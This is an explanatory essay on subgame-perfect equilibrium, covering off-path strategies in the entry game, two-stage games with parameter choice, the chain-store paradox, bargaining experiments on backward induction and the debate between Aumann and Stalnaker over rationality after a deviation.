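# Off-path strategies in subgame-perfect equilibrium and in two-stage games with parameter choice

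## Strategies, subgames and equilibrium in games with several stages

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's, or player's, result depends on what the others do as well. Players often act one after another. For example, a firm builds a factory before it sets a price, and a plaintiff files suit before offering to settle. The standard solution for such games is subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is a set of plans, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing their own plan at any point the game might reach, including points it would not reach if everyone followed the plans. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, credits the idea to the German economist Reinhard Selten, who published it in 1965. It narrows the looser concept of equilibrium that John Nash introduced in 1950.

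Selten's article, written in German, is about an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Henderson, who edits an economics encyclopedia, translates its title as "An oligopoly model with demand inertia". Economists went on to use the article's definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium widely. Stating the definition requires a few terms, and one small game can introduce most of them.

### The entry game

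A firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. A second firm, the entrant, decides whether to come in. If it stays out, the game is over and the incumbent keeps its monopoly. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and then either accommodates the newcomer, so that the two share the market, or fights it with a price war. With the entrant's payoff first, the game looks like this:

```
Entrant
 ├─ Out ───────────────────────  0, 4
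 └─ Enter ── Incumbent
              ├─ Accommodate ──  2, 2
              └─ Fight ────────  −1, 0
```

Nearly every textbook has a version of this game with its own payoffs. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, derives them from a market in which a monopoly earns 300, entry costs 10, two firms at peace split 100, and a price war leaves nothing to split. The entrant therefore gets 40 from peaceful entry and −10 from a price war. The firms rank the outcomes as they do here. The entrant likes peaceful entry best and a price war least, while the incumbent likes its monopoly best and a price war least. Only this ranking matters as long as neither firm chooses at random.

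The diagram is a game tree. Each branching point is a point where a player chooses, each branch is an action, and each end shows the payoffs. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines such a game by its players, all the action sequences that can end it, whose turn it is after any unfinished sequence, and each player's preferences over the endings. The entry game has three endings and two points at which a player moves.

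A full description of a game also specifies what players know when they move; the incumbent, for example, knows that the entrant has come in. A game has perfect information if players move one at a time and whoever moves knows every earlier choice. Many games lack it, because two firms set their prices simultaneously or because one of them acts in secret. Theorists represent both cases with information sets, which are groups of points in the tree that the player to move cannot tell apart. To draw two simultaneous choices, they show one firm moving first and put all of the other firm's points into a single information set. *Sequential Games* (2026), a textbook from Bocconi University, treats this as a harmless misrepresentation, since a firm that cannot see the other's choice is in the same position as if both moved at once. The available actions must be identical at every point in an information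 set, or the player could use them to infer its position.

### Actions and strategies

An action is one choice at one point, while a strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every situation in which the player could have to move. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Extensive Form Games with Complete Information*, illustrate the difference with a friend who plays in your place. Your instructions to the friend are a strategy only if they cover every circumstance that might come up.

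Counting makes the difference plain. Suppose a first mover chooses Left or Right, and a second mover sees the choice and answers Up or Down. The second mover has two actions but four strategies:

| Strategy | Answer to Left | Answer to Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Up |
| 2 | Up | Down |
| 3 | Down | Up |
| 4 | Down | Down |

Only strategies 2 and 3 make the second mover's response depend on the first mover's choice. If the second mover could not see that choice, only strategies 1 and 4 would be available, because the response would have to be the same after either choice.

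The number of pure strategies a player has is the product of the numbers of actions available at each information set where the player moves. In an example from *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), one player proposes one of three ways to divide two units of a good and the other says yes or no. The responder's strategy must specify an answer to each possible proposal, even though only one will be made, so the responder has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies.

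In the entry game the incumbent moves at only one point, so it has just two strategies, which are easy to mistake for actions. The strategy "fight" means "fight if the entrant comes in", so an incumbent can hold it without ever fighting.

A player's strategy must specify an action even at points that the player's own earlier choices rule out, which the everyday meaning of "strategy" does not require. Osborne agrees with readers who find the word inappropriate for this reason, but still uses it.

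The players' strategies determine the course of the game, apart from chance events such as dice rolls. Play starts at the top of the tree, and at each point the player to move takes the action their strategy prescribes, until the game ends. If the strategies form an equilibrium, the resulting sequence of choices is the equilibrium path. Parts of the game that play does not reach when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies are off-path branches, and a choice that departs from a player's own equilibrium strategy is a deviation. Rasmusen insists on distinguishing the path from the equilibrium, which is the whole set of strategies, including the replies to deviations that nobody makes. Different sets of strategies can share a path. For example, if the entrant stays out, the path is the same whether the incumbent planned to fight or to accommodate.

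### Two Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone. In symbols, write sᵢ for a strategy of player i, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, uᵢ for player i's payoff, and a star for the equilibrium strategies. The condition, which has to hold for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ, is

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*).

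To find the Nash equilibria of the entry game, put one player's strategies in the rows and the other's in the columns:

| | Accommodate if entry | Fight if entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, (Enter, Accommodate) and (Out, Fight). At (Enter, Accommodate), the entrant would drop from 2 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 2 to 0 by fighting. At (Out, Fight), the entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 4 whatever it planned to do, because the entrant stays out. At (Enter, Fight), each player would gain by switching alone. At (Out, Accommodate), the entrant would earn 2 by entering.

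The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomising: (Enter, Accommodate) and (Out, Fight). If the incumbent can randomise, there are also equilibria in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight with probability q < 1. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q, so staying out is a best response whenever q is at least two thirds.

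The profile (Out, Fight) is odd because the incumbent plans to fight if the entrant enters, although it would not want to fight once entry had occurred. The plan does not lower the incumbent's payoff, but only because entry never occurs. This is not visible in the payoff table, which omits the order of moves and has the same four cells as a game in which both firms commit simultaneously.

### Subgames and backward induction

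Selten's remedy was to apply Nash's condition to the parts of the game as well as to the whole. A subgame is a part that starts at a point where everyone knows all earlier choices and that can be treated as a game of its own. *Game Theory* (Slantchev 2008) defines it by three conditions. It starts at a single point, it contains everything that can follow from that point, and it never cuts through an information set, so if a player cannot tell two points apart, the subgame contains both or neither. Most authors count the whole game as a subgame of itself. The entry game then has two subgames, the whole game and the part after Enter, where only the incumbent has a choice to make.

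A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. Equivalently, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (Selten, 1994), the text of a Nobel lecture, calls an equilibrium subgame perfect if it induces an equilibrium on every subgame. Since the whole game is one of the subgames, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but the entry game shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

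The usual method for finding subgame-perfect equilibria is backward induction, which starts at the end of the tree. In the last subgame, the incumbent gets 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, so it accommodates. Replacing that subgame with its payoffs, (2, 2), leaves the entrant a choice between 2 for entering and 0 for staying out, so it enters. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore (Enter, Accommodate).

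(Out, Fight) fails in the subgame after Enter, because Fight is not the incumbent's best action there. That subgame lies off the path, but the entrant stayed out only because of what it expected there. Economists say that the incumbent's threat is not credible. According to Slantchev, Selten's 1965 article made this point with a game of the same structure. Player 1 can end the game with payoffs 2, 2, or hand the move to player 2, who chooses between 3, 1 and 0, 0. If player 2 plans to pick 0, 0, player 1 does better by ending the game, but player 2 would drop that plan if given the move.

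Backward induction gives a single answer here because the incumbent is never indifferent. In Osborne's variant, fighting gives the incumbent a payoff of 2, the same as accommodating, so either reply to entry is a best action and both Nash equilibria are subgame perfect. A game can therefore have more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Every finite game with perfect information has at least one, because one can work back from the last moves and settle any tie arbitrarily.

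When players move simultaneously inside a subgame, each player's best action depends on what the others do. Backward induction still works if we find a Nash equilibrium of the subgame, replace the subgame with that equilibrium's payoffs, and continue up the tree. We need this version for two-stage games.

### Two-stage games with parameter choice

In many economic models, the players first choose a parameter and then compete in a second stage. The parameter fixes the payoffs, available actions or objectives for that stage. With two players, the game runs as follows.

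1. Player 1 chooses a parameter p₁ and, at the same time, player 2 chooses p₂.
2. Both players learn the pair (p₁, p₂).
3. Player 1 chooses an action a₁ and, at the same time, player 2 chooses a₂. The parameters may limit which actions are available.
4. Player i receives uᵢ(p₁, p₂, a₁, a₂).

A strategy for player i consists of a parameter pᵢ and a response function rᵢ, which gives an action rᵢ(p₁, p₂) for each pair of parameters the player could observe. The response must be a function and not a single action because a strategy specifies what the player would do in every situation that could arise, which is also why the second mover above had four strategies and not two.

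An appendix to *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) contains a two-stage game with two principals. Each principal first chooses a distorted belief about the opponent for an agent who will play on the principal's behalf. The agents then play, and an agent's strategy is a function that assigns a move to every pair of distorted beliefs.

Each pair (p₁, p₂) leads to its own subgame. If each player has three parameters to choose from, there are nine second-stage subgames, and play reaches only one of them. Subgame perfection puts two conditions on the strategies (p₁*, r₁*) and (p₂*, r₂*).

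The first condition is that for every pair (p₁, p₂), including the eight that do not occur, the actions r₁*(p₁, p₂) and r₂*(p₁, p₂) form a Nash equilibrium of the second-stage game that follows that pair.

The second concerns the parameters. Let Vᵢ(p₁, p₂) be the payoff player i gets when the parameters are p₁ and p₂ and both players go on to follow their response functions:

Vᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁, p₂, r₁*(p₁, p₂), r₂*(p₁, p₂)).

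Then p₁* and p₂* must be a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs V₁ and V₂. That is, V₁(p₁*, p₂*) ≥ V₁(p₁, p₂*) for every p₁ that player 1 could have chosen, and likewise for player 2. The right-hand side depends on the second-stage actions that would follow a parameter player 1 does not choose, so the inequality cannot be checked unless those actions are specified.

Three standard instances:

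- **Capacity before price.** Two firms build plants, see each other's capacity, and then set prices.
- **Location before price.** Two shops each pick a spot along a street and then set prices for customers who would rather not walk far.
- **Managers' incentives before output.** Two owners each write a bonus contract for a manager, and the managers, knowing both contracts, decide how much to produce.

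In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman published the best-known model in which firms choose capacities and then prices. Selten uses it as an example in his Nobel lecture. Real firms do not wait until they have finished building to set prices, and Selten explains that the order of the stages usually represents how long-term each decision is. A change of capacity might take two years to come into effect and a change of price one day, so a firm that is setting its price treats capacities as given. He supports this reading with a theorem. If players make all their decisions afresh in every period, with long delays on some and short delays on others, then repeating the subgame-perfect equilibrium strategies of the staged game in each period is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ongoing game.

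## Why an equilibrium must answer for choices nobody makes

The condition on parameters in a two-stage game can seem odd because it depends on actions that nobody takes. The reason is easiest to see in the entry game, which has only one off-path branch.

Suppose someone proposes "the entrant stays out" as the solution of that game. This fully describes what happens, since the game ends when the entrant stays out. But calling it an equilibrium means claiming that the entrant could not do better by entering, and that depends on how the incumbent would respond. Staying out gives the entrant 0, while entering would give it −1 if the incumbent fought and 2 if it accommodated. So the claim is true if the incumbent would fight and false if it would accommodate. Until the proposal specifies the incumbent's response, it is incomplete and the claim is neither true nor false.

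The same reasoning applies beyond the entry game. A set of choices is an equilibrium only if no player can gain by deviating. When other players move after a deviation, the gain can depend on how they respond, so we cannot check for an equilibrium until their responses are specified. When everyone moves at once, nobody can react to a deviation, so a list of the actions taken is enough. In some sequential games, a deviation leaves the player worse off however the others respond, so we could rule it out without specifying their responses, but the entry game is not one of these.

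### Specified responses and optimal responses

Nash equilibrium already requires off-path responses to be specified, because it is a condition on complete strategies. Subgame perfection also requires them to be optimal, meaning that the player would want to carry them out if play got that far. People often confuse these two requirements.

So it is a mistake to think that Nash equilibrium concerns only the path and that the rest of the tree comes in with Selten. The equilibrium (Out, Fight) depends on an off-path response as heavily as any subgame-perfect equilibrium does. The four combinations of pure strategies in the entry game show how the two checks come apart:

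| Strategies | Does anyone gain by departing alone? | Is the incumbent's reply optimal once the entrant is in? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter, Accommodate | No | Yes |
| Out, Fight | No | No |
| Out, Accommodate | Yes, the entrant gains 2 by entering | Yes |
| Enter, Fight | Yes, both do | No |

The Nash condition on the whole game doesn't rule out (Out, Fight), and checking only the incumbent's reply doesn't rule out (Out, Accommodate). A subgame-perfect equilibrium must pass both checks, so neither profile qualifies.

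Optimality rules out only one of the pure-strategy equilibria here, but in other games it can rule out far more. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* give an example with two firms that sell the same good. Firm 1 chooses an output q₁, and firm 2 sees it before choosing q₂. The price is 1000 − q₁ − q₂, or zero if that is negative, and each unit costs 100 to make. Firm 2's best reply to any q₁ up to 900 is 450 − q₁/2. Given that reply, firm 1 does best to produce 450, firm 2 produces 225, and firm 1 earns 101,250. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

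There are many other Nash equilibria, including one in which firm 1 produces only 64. Firm 2's strategy is to produce 418, its best reply, if firm 1 produces 64, and 1000 if firm 1 produces anything else. Since 1000 units from firm 2 would drive the price to zero, firm 1 produces 64 and makes a profit of 26,752, while firm 2 makes 174,724. Neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. But if firm 1 did produce 450, firm 2 would lose 100,000 by producing 1000 as planned, when it could earn 50,625 by producing 225.

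The number 64 is not special. When firm 2 replies optimally, firm 1 earns q₁(450 − q₁/2), which is at least zero for every output from 0 to 900. A threat to flood the market after any other choice therefore supports any output in that range, so Nash equilibrium alone barely restricts firm 1's output.

### Credibility

Such threats survive the Nash condition because a player's plan for a branch that play does not reach has no effect on that player's payoff. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, point out that a monopolist's plan to fight entry does not lower its payoff if no entry occurs. A player can therefore plan something ruinous on an unreached branch and still be playing a best response. The plan does affect the other players, since it determines what they would get by deviating, and this is how an empty threat deters them.

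Planning to fight leaves the incumbent's payoff unchanged only if entry is certain not to occur. Rasmusen shows this with small mistakes, which game theorists call trembles. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but comes in by accident with probability ε. An incumbent that plans to fight expects 4(1 − ε), and one that plans to accommodate expects 4(1 − ε) + 2ε. Accommodating is better by 2ε, however small ε is. Allowing for trembles is not equivalent to requiring subgame perfection, though. In another of Rasmusen's examples, trembles also eliminate a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because one player stays out for fear that the other will slip.

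A natural objection is that firms can sometimes bind themselves. Rasmusen considers two ways to model this. The modeller could accept equilibria that are not subgame perfect, or add a move to the game tree at which the incumbent commits to fight. Rasmusen prefers adding the move because the modeller can then let players commit to some actions and not others.

His nuisance suits, which are lawsuits with little chance of success, show what a commitment does to an off-path branch. In an illustrative example, a plaintiff can pay 1 to file a suit, demand a settlement, and go to trial if the defendant refuses. A trial costs each side 10, and the plaintiff would win 4 on average. After a refusal, the plaintiff would give up, because giving up means a total loss of 1 and a trial would mean an average total loss of 7. The defendant knows this and would refuse, so the plaintiff never files.

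Now suppose the plaintiff can pay the lawyer's 10 in advance, with no refund. After a refusal, the plaintiff would end up with −11 by giving up and −7 by going to trial, and so would go to trial. The defendant expects to lose 14 at trial and will pay up to 14 to avoid it. If the plaintiff demands 14, the suit brings a profit of 3. Neither version of the game reaches a refusal or a trial, but their outcomes differ because the plaintiff would respond differently to a refusal.

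### The chain-store game

Selten devised the standard example in which optimal off-path responses lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and one local competitor in each town must decide whether to open a shop. The competitors decide in turn, and everyone sees all earlier moves. In each town, if the competitor stays out, the chain gets 5 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor enters, the chain either accommodates, and both get 2, or starts a price war, and both get 0. The chain wants to maximize its total over all the towns.

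Backward induction begins with town 20. The chain has no later competitor to deter, so it would accommodate entry, and the last competitor enters. In town 19 a price war would cost the chain 2 and could not prevent entry in town 20, so the chain accommodates there too, and competitor 19 enters. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40. The Nash condition excludes much less. According to Ohio State University's notes, any sequence in which each town has either no entry or peaceful entry is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. With 20 towns there are 2²⁰ such sequences, more than a million.

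The chain could instead fight every entrant in the first 17 towns and give way in the last three. If the competitors expect this, the first 17 stay out and the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of those 17 enter and the chain fights them, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, still more than the 40 it would earn by giving way in all 20 towns.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, did not dispute the induction, but he thought that well-informed players could not be expected to follow it. He called this disagreement between the reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and attributed it to the limits of human rationality. He proposed that people make decisions on three levels, routine, imagination and reasoning, and that someone can see the rational solution on the level of reasoning and still act on a decision made on another level.

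The trouble also shows in what subgame perfection requires after a deviation. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes that the first seven competitors trust the induction and enter, and that the chain fights all seven. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium the eighth competitor still enters, because the chain will accommodate from town 8 onwards. But the chain has by then done seven times what the induction ruled out. If competitors 8 through 16 take this evidence seriously and stay out, the chain collects 9 × 5 = 45 in those nine towns alone, enough to make up for what it lost by fighting.

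I think this is the best argument against the requirement in games with many stages. It does not apply to the entry game, where a single entry gives nobody a reason to doubt that the incumbent prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 0.

 

Kreps and Wilson showed that deterrence returns if competitors think there is a small probability that the chain enjoys price wars. A competitor gains b from peaceful entry and loses 1 − b in a price war. With n towns left, including the competitor's own, the competitor stays out as long as the probability that the chain enjoys price wars is above bⁿ. In their example, b is 1/2 and the probability starts at 1/10. Since 1/10 is above (1/2)⁴ but below (1/2)³, competitors stay out until only three towns remain. In a game with 20 towns, the first 17 competitors stay out.

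In this game, an ordinary chain would fight an early entrant, because giving way would reveal that it does not enjoy fighting, and the remaining competitors would all enter. Carrying out its threat is now optimal. Kreps and Wilson change the game but still require optimal responses everywhere, using sequential equilibrium, which adds beliefs about what a player cannot observe. Trockel accepts this as a description of real markets but not as an answer to Selten, whose story leaves no doubt about anyone's payoffs.

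In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) argues instead that a player should attach subjective probabilities to every later choice in the game and work backwards from those. To value a deviation, the player still needs a view of what happens on every branch, but no longer has to assume that the others' responses are optimal. In the entry game, an entrant who reasons like this decides by how likely it thinks a fight is, whatever the incumbent's payoffs are.

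### Players who do not look ahead

A more practical objection is that real players ignore branches they do not expect to reach, so a theory of their behavior should not depend on those branches.

Players sometimes do think about choices that end up not being made. In the ultimatum game, one person offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the subgame-perfect offer is nothing, or next to nothing. Osborne describes the first experiment, with 42 economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s. The proposers asked for 65% of the money on average, and for 69% when they played again a week later. Responders refused almost 20% of the offers. One explanation he discusses is that proposers make decent offers because they fear a refusal. If that is right, they were considering a branch they hoped to avoid, and they expected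 a response there that a player who cares only about money would not give.

*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) examined how far ahead people look when they bargain. Its subjects bargained in pairs for up to three rounds. One player proposed how to divide a sum of money. If the other refused, the sum shrank and the other made a proposal. After a second refusal, the first player made a last proposal over a still smaller sum. If the sums are $5, $2.50 and $1.25, the first player could take the whole $1.25 in the last round, so in the second round the other player would have to offer $1.25 and would keep $1.25. The first player should therefore open with an offer of $1.25, and the other should accept it. Rounds two and three never happen in this equilibrium, but the opening offer depends on what the players would do in them.

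The experimenters hid the pies behind boxes on a computer screen. Subjects could open the boxes one at a time, as often as they liked, and the computer recorded what they looked at. They could not write down the amounts, which varied from game to game. *Measuring cognition in economic decisions* (Crawford, 2015) describes the search pattern associated with backward induction, in which a player looks at the last pie first, then goes back and forth between the last and the second, and then between the second and the first.

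Untrained subjects mostly did not use backward induction. According to Crawford, about 10% never looked at the last pie, and many of the rest did not search in the order that backward induction calls for. The further a subject's search was from that order, the further their decisions were from the equilibrium. The usual failure was therefore to look at the later rounds without using them properly. Some subjects treated the opening round as if it were an ultimatum game, and others looked only one round ahead.

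The average opening offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the subgame-perfect offer of $1.25. To find out why, the experimenters replaced the human opponent with a computer program that the subjects knew would play the subgame-perfect strategy. Fairness and fear of an angry refusal should matter little against a program, but offers fell only to $1.84 (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 1998 working paper). After the subjects were taught backward induction, their offers to the program fell to $1.22, and their searches came close to the expected pattern. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation explained most of the gap and fairness some of it. Crawford reads the same study as showing that the two contributed about equally.

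Critics of such experiments say that the sums are small and the subjects inexperienced. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 40 years of episodes of *The Price Is Right*, an American game show with larger prizes. In one part of every episode, the contestants play a sequential game that backward induction can solve. The paper reports failures of backward induction there as well.

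The usual response is that the requirement tests a proposed equilibrium and does not describe how anyone thinks. Whether a chess move is the best one available depends on the replies to the other moves, including replies the player never considered. Similarly, whoever claims that a set of strategies is an equilibrium has to check every branch, but the players do not. This answers the objection as it stands, because the claim that no player gains by deviating means the same thing whether or not the players examined the deviations.

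Defending subgame perfection purely as a test also means giving up the claim that it describes actual choices. *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (Camerer 1997) begins with the question of whether game theory is meant to describe them. To treat strategies that pass the test as a good forecast, we need reason to think that the players can do the calculation, or have learned its result from experience, and that the payoffs in the model are the ones they care about. The $1.25 offer that passed the test in the bargaining experiment was a poor forecast for untrained subjects but a good one for subjects who had received instruction and faced a program whose strategy they knew.

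It need not be good advice either. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers were near $1.68, about halfway between the equilibrium offer of $1.25 and $2.11. A trained player may know the equilibrium offer and still have reason to offer more if the other player is likely to refuse $1.25.

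## Why a player also plans for moves after its own deviation

In the entry game, the only off-path move was the other firm's reply. But a strategy must also specify what a player would do after departing from its own plan. The reason for this is less obvious than the reason to plan for an opponent's moves, and a game with three moves illustrates it.

Player 1 first chooses between Out and In. Out ends the game, and both players get a payoff of 2. After In, player 2 either stops, in which case both players get 1, or continues. If player 2 continues, player 1 chooses between L and R. Both players get 3 after L, while after R player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0.

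```
Player 1
 ├─ Out ─────────────────────────────  2, 2
 └─ In ── Player 2
           ├─ Stop ──────────────────  1, 1
           └─ Continue ── Player 1
                           ├─ L ─────  3, 3
                           └─ R ─────  4, 0
```

Whether Out is the right choice depends on what player 1 would do at the last move. If player 1 would choose R, player 2 gets 0 by continuing and 1 by stopping. Player 2 therefore stops, In is worth 1 to player 1, and Out is better. If player 1 would choose L, player 2 gets 3 by continuing and therefore continues. In is then worth 3 to player 1, and Out is a mistake. So Out is right only because player 1 would choose R at the last move, even though the game never reaches that move after Out.

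Player 1 would choose R at the last move because its payoff is higher than L's. By backward induction, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for player 1 to play "Out, and R at the last move" and for player 2 to stop. Both players would prefer payoffs of (3, 3), but player 2 would have to trust player 1 to choose L when R gives player 1 more.

The Nash condition does not restrict player 1's choice at the last move, so "Out, and L at the last move" together with "stop" is also a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 would actually choose L, player 2 should continue.

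### What a plan for an excluded move means

A player's own needs do not explain why its plan has to cover the points that the plan avoids. On the plainest reading, a strategy is a set of instructions to oneself, and R is what player 1 has resolved to do if the last move ever comes. But a player who follows the instruction to choose Out never uses the instruction to play R. Such a player never needs to reconsider, either. Osborne shows that if a plan is optimal at the start and everyone sticks to their strategies, it stays optimal at every point that play reaches.

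*Sequential Games* distinguishes between a strategy as a description of how a player behaves in each situation and a strategy as the player's own plan. The two coincide for a player who always carries out the plan. A player who planned Out but has reached the last move has already deviated from the plan, so it is unclear whether the rest of it still predicts the player's behavior.

Another reading treats the extra instruction as a plan in case the player makes a mistake. Player 1's strategy then means "I intend to choose Out, but if I choose In by mistake, I will choose R later". Osborne connects this reading to experience. People play the game many times against changing opponents and occasionally err or experiment, so in the long run everyone learns what happens after every choice, without having to know the others' payoffs or think about how rational they are.

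In 1975, Selten proposed a definition of equilibrium that accounts for players' mistakes. He considered versions of a game in which players must choose every available move with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is called trembling-hand perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of such versions as those minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

Suppose player 1 slips from Out to In with probability ε, and player 2 slips from stopping to continuing with probability δ. As in the entry game, these slips give player 1 a reason to plan the better reply, because planning R then earns about εδ more than planning L. If player 1 also slips from R to L with probability λ, player 2 expects 3λ from continuing and 1 from stopping, so player 2 prefers to stop as long as λ is below one third. When all the slips are small, player 2 therefore plans to stop and player 1 prefers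 Out.

This works only if the slips occur at individual moves. If player 1 instead slipped only once, from one complete strategy to another, an intended "Out, and L" might turn into "In, and R" more than twice as often as into "In, and L", and then player 2 would be right to stop. Player 1 would have no reason to prefer R to L in the plan, since Out gives a payoff of 2 either way. "Out, and L" would therefore survive although it is not part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Slips at individual moves rule this out, but they require the assumption that a slip at the first move is no evidence about what the same player will do at the last.

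The third reading treats the extra instruction as a belief held by other players. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of a strategy does not fit the way theorists use the term, for example in games where a player moves more than once. He holds that an equilibrium strategy includes both the plan of action and the considerations that make it optimal. Here the plan is just Out, and the consideration behind it is that player 2 would stop after In, expecting R. In Osborne's account, player 1 chooses Out and believes that, after In, player 2 would believe that player 1 was going to choose R.

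If R is an instruction, player 1 can privately decide to play L instead, but if R is what player 2 expects, player 2 will still stop whatever player 1 privately decides.

The belief interpretation applies to fewer games, though. Osborne presents it for finite games in which each player has a single best action at every point, and says that it is not tenable when a player has several best actions or when players move simultaneously. Two-stage games with parameter choice usually have simultaneous moves in the second stage, so the interpretation based on rare mistakes and long experience is safer for them.

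### Reduced strategies

"Out, and L" and "Out, and R" lead to the same ending whatever player 2 does, so it is tempting to merge them. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a reduced strategy, which keeps only the moves that are consistent with the player's own earlier moves. Player 1 has four full strategies but only three reduced ones:

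| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In, then L** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **In, then R** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

Reduced strategies are enough to work out how the game will go and to find its Nash equilibria. The only pure-strategy equilibrium in the table is (Out, Stop), which stands for two equilibria in full strategies, one with L and one with R. In general, each equilibrium in reduced strategies represents a group of full equilibria, and every full Nash equilibrium belongs to exactly one group.

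We lose the means to check subgame perfection, because the row "Out" does not specify whether player 1 would choose L or R. We need to know that to judge whether stopping is player 2's best action after In.

A longer game makes the loss larger. In the tutorial's version of the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, for up to six moves. The payoffs for stopping at each successive move are (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and if nobody stops they are (6, 5). Each player has eight full strategies and four reduced ones. In the reduced game's only pure-strategy equilibrium, both players stop at their first opportunity. This corresponds to 4 × 4 = 16 equilibria in full strategies, which differ only in what the players would do later. Only the one in which both players would stop at every move is subgame perfect.

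We can still recover the backward-induction outcome from the reduced table. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. "In, then R" weakly dominates "In, then L", so we delete the latter. Stop then weakly dominates Continue, and once Continue is deleted, Out beats "In, then R". These deletions follow the order of backward induction, from the last move to the first. A sequence of deletions that recovers this outcome exists in every finite game with perfect information in which the player to move is never indifferent between endings that are still possible. But the order matters, and in one of the tutorial's examples, another sequence deletes the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

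### Is a player who has just deviated still rational?

Player 2 moves only if player 1 has made a choice that backward induction rules out. The argument that predicts R also predicted that player 1 would choose Out, and player 1 did not. Theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether player 2 should still trust that argument.

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987. He argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a rational player stays on the path because of what would happen after a deviation. But a player who deviated would be behaving irrationally, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence when they respond.

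In the Out/In game, player 2 does better by continuing if player 1 will choose L with probability above one third. Somebody who has just made one irrational choice might well make another, so a probability that high is not absurd. But if player 2 reasons this way, entering is rational for player 1, who can get 4 by choosing R after player 2 continues.

The economist Philip Reny argued that confidence in rationality cannot last through every part of such a game. Suppose both players are rational, both believe this, both believe that both believe it, and so on, and that all this remains true after player 1 chooses In. Then player 1 must have expected player 2 to stop, and gave up a payoff of 2 to get 1. That is irrational, so at least one of the suppositions must be false after In. *Backward induction in games* lists Reny and Binmore among several critics who consider the assumptions behind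 backward induction implausible or even incoherent.

Robert Aumann answered in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, their strategies are the ones that backward induction selects. The theorem applies to finite games with perfect information and without the kind of ties described above. In Aumann's model, each possible state of the world specifies a complete strategy for every player. Players know their own strategies but may not know which state is the true one. A player is rational if, at every point where that player could have to move, there is no other strategy that the player knows would give a higher payoff from that point on. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

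The proof is short in the Out/In game. Player 1 knows that R gives a payoff of 4 and L gives 3, so a rational player 1's strategy includes R. Player 2 knows that player 1 is rational and would choose R, so player 2's strategy includes "stop". Player 1 knows this and chooses Out. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta proved the general theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs, so the dispute is about the theorem's premises.

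The disputed premise is that players are rational at every point, including points they know play will never reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality. *Counterfactuals in wonderland* (Samet 2005) explains that, in the model, this premise means each player knows that everyone would follow the backward-induction path after a deviation. Critics can grant that the players know each other to be rational when the game begins, but deny that this knowledge settles what player 2 would think after In, since it rules out In. Binmore adds that Aumann insists his conclusions do not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore argues that those conclusions therefore cannot establish that it is rational to stay on the path.

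Robert Stalnaker took the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion. *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (Stalnaker 1996) starts from the observation that deliberation involves reasoning about situations that the agent knows will never occur. *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker 1998) argues that the rationality of a choice then depends on what the players believe and how they would revise their beliefs after a surprise. At a conference round table in 1998, Aumann said that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker said that it does not. According to Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, both had proved their theorems correctly but differed over how to read the phrase "if the player were to reach this point, the player would be rational there".

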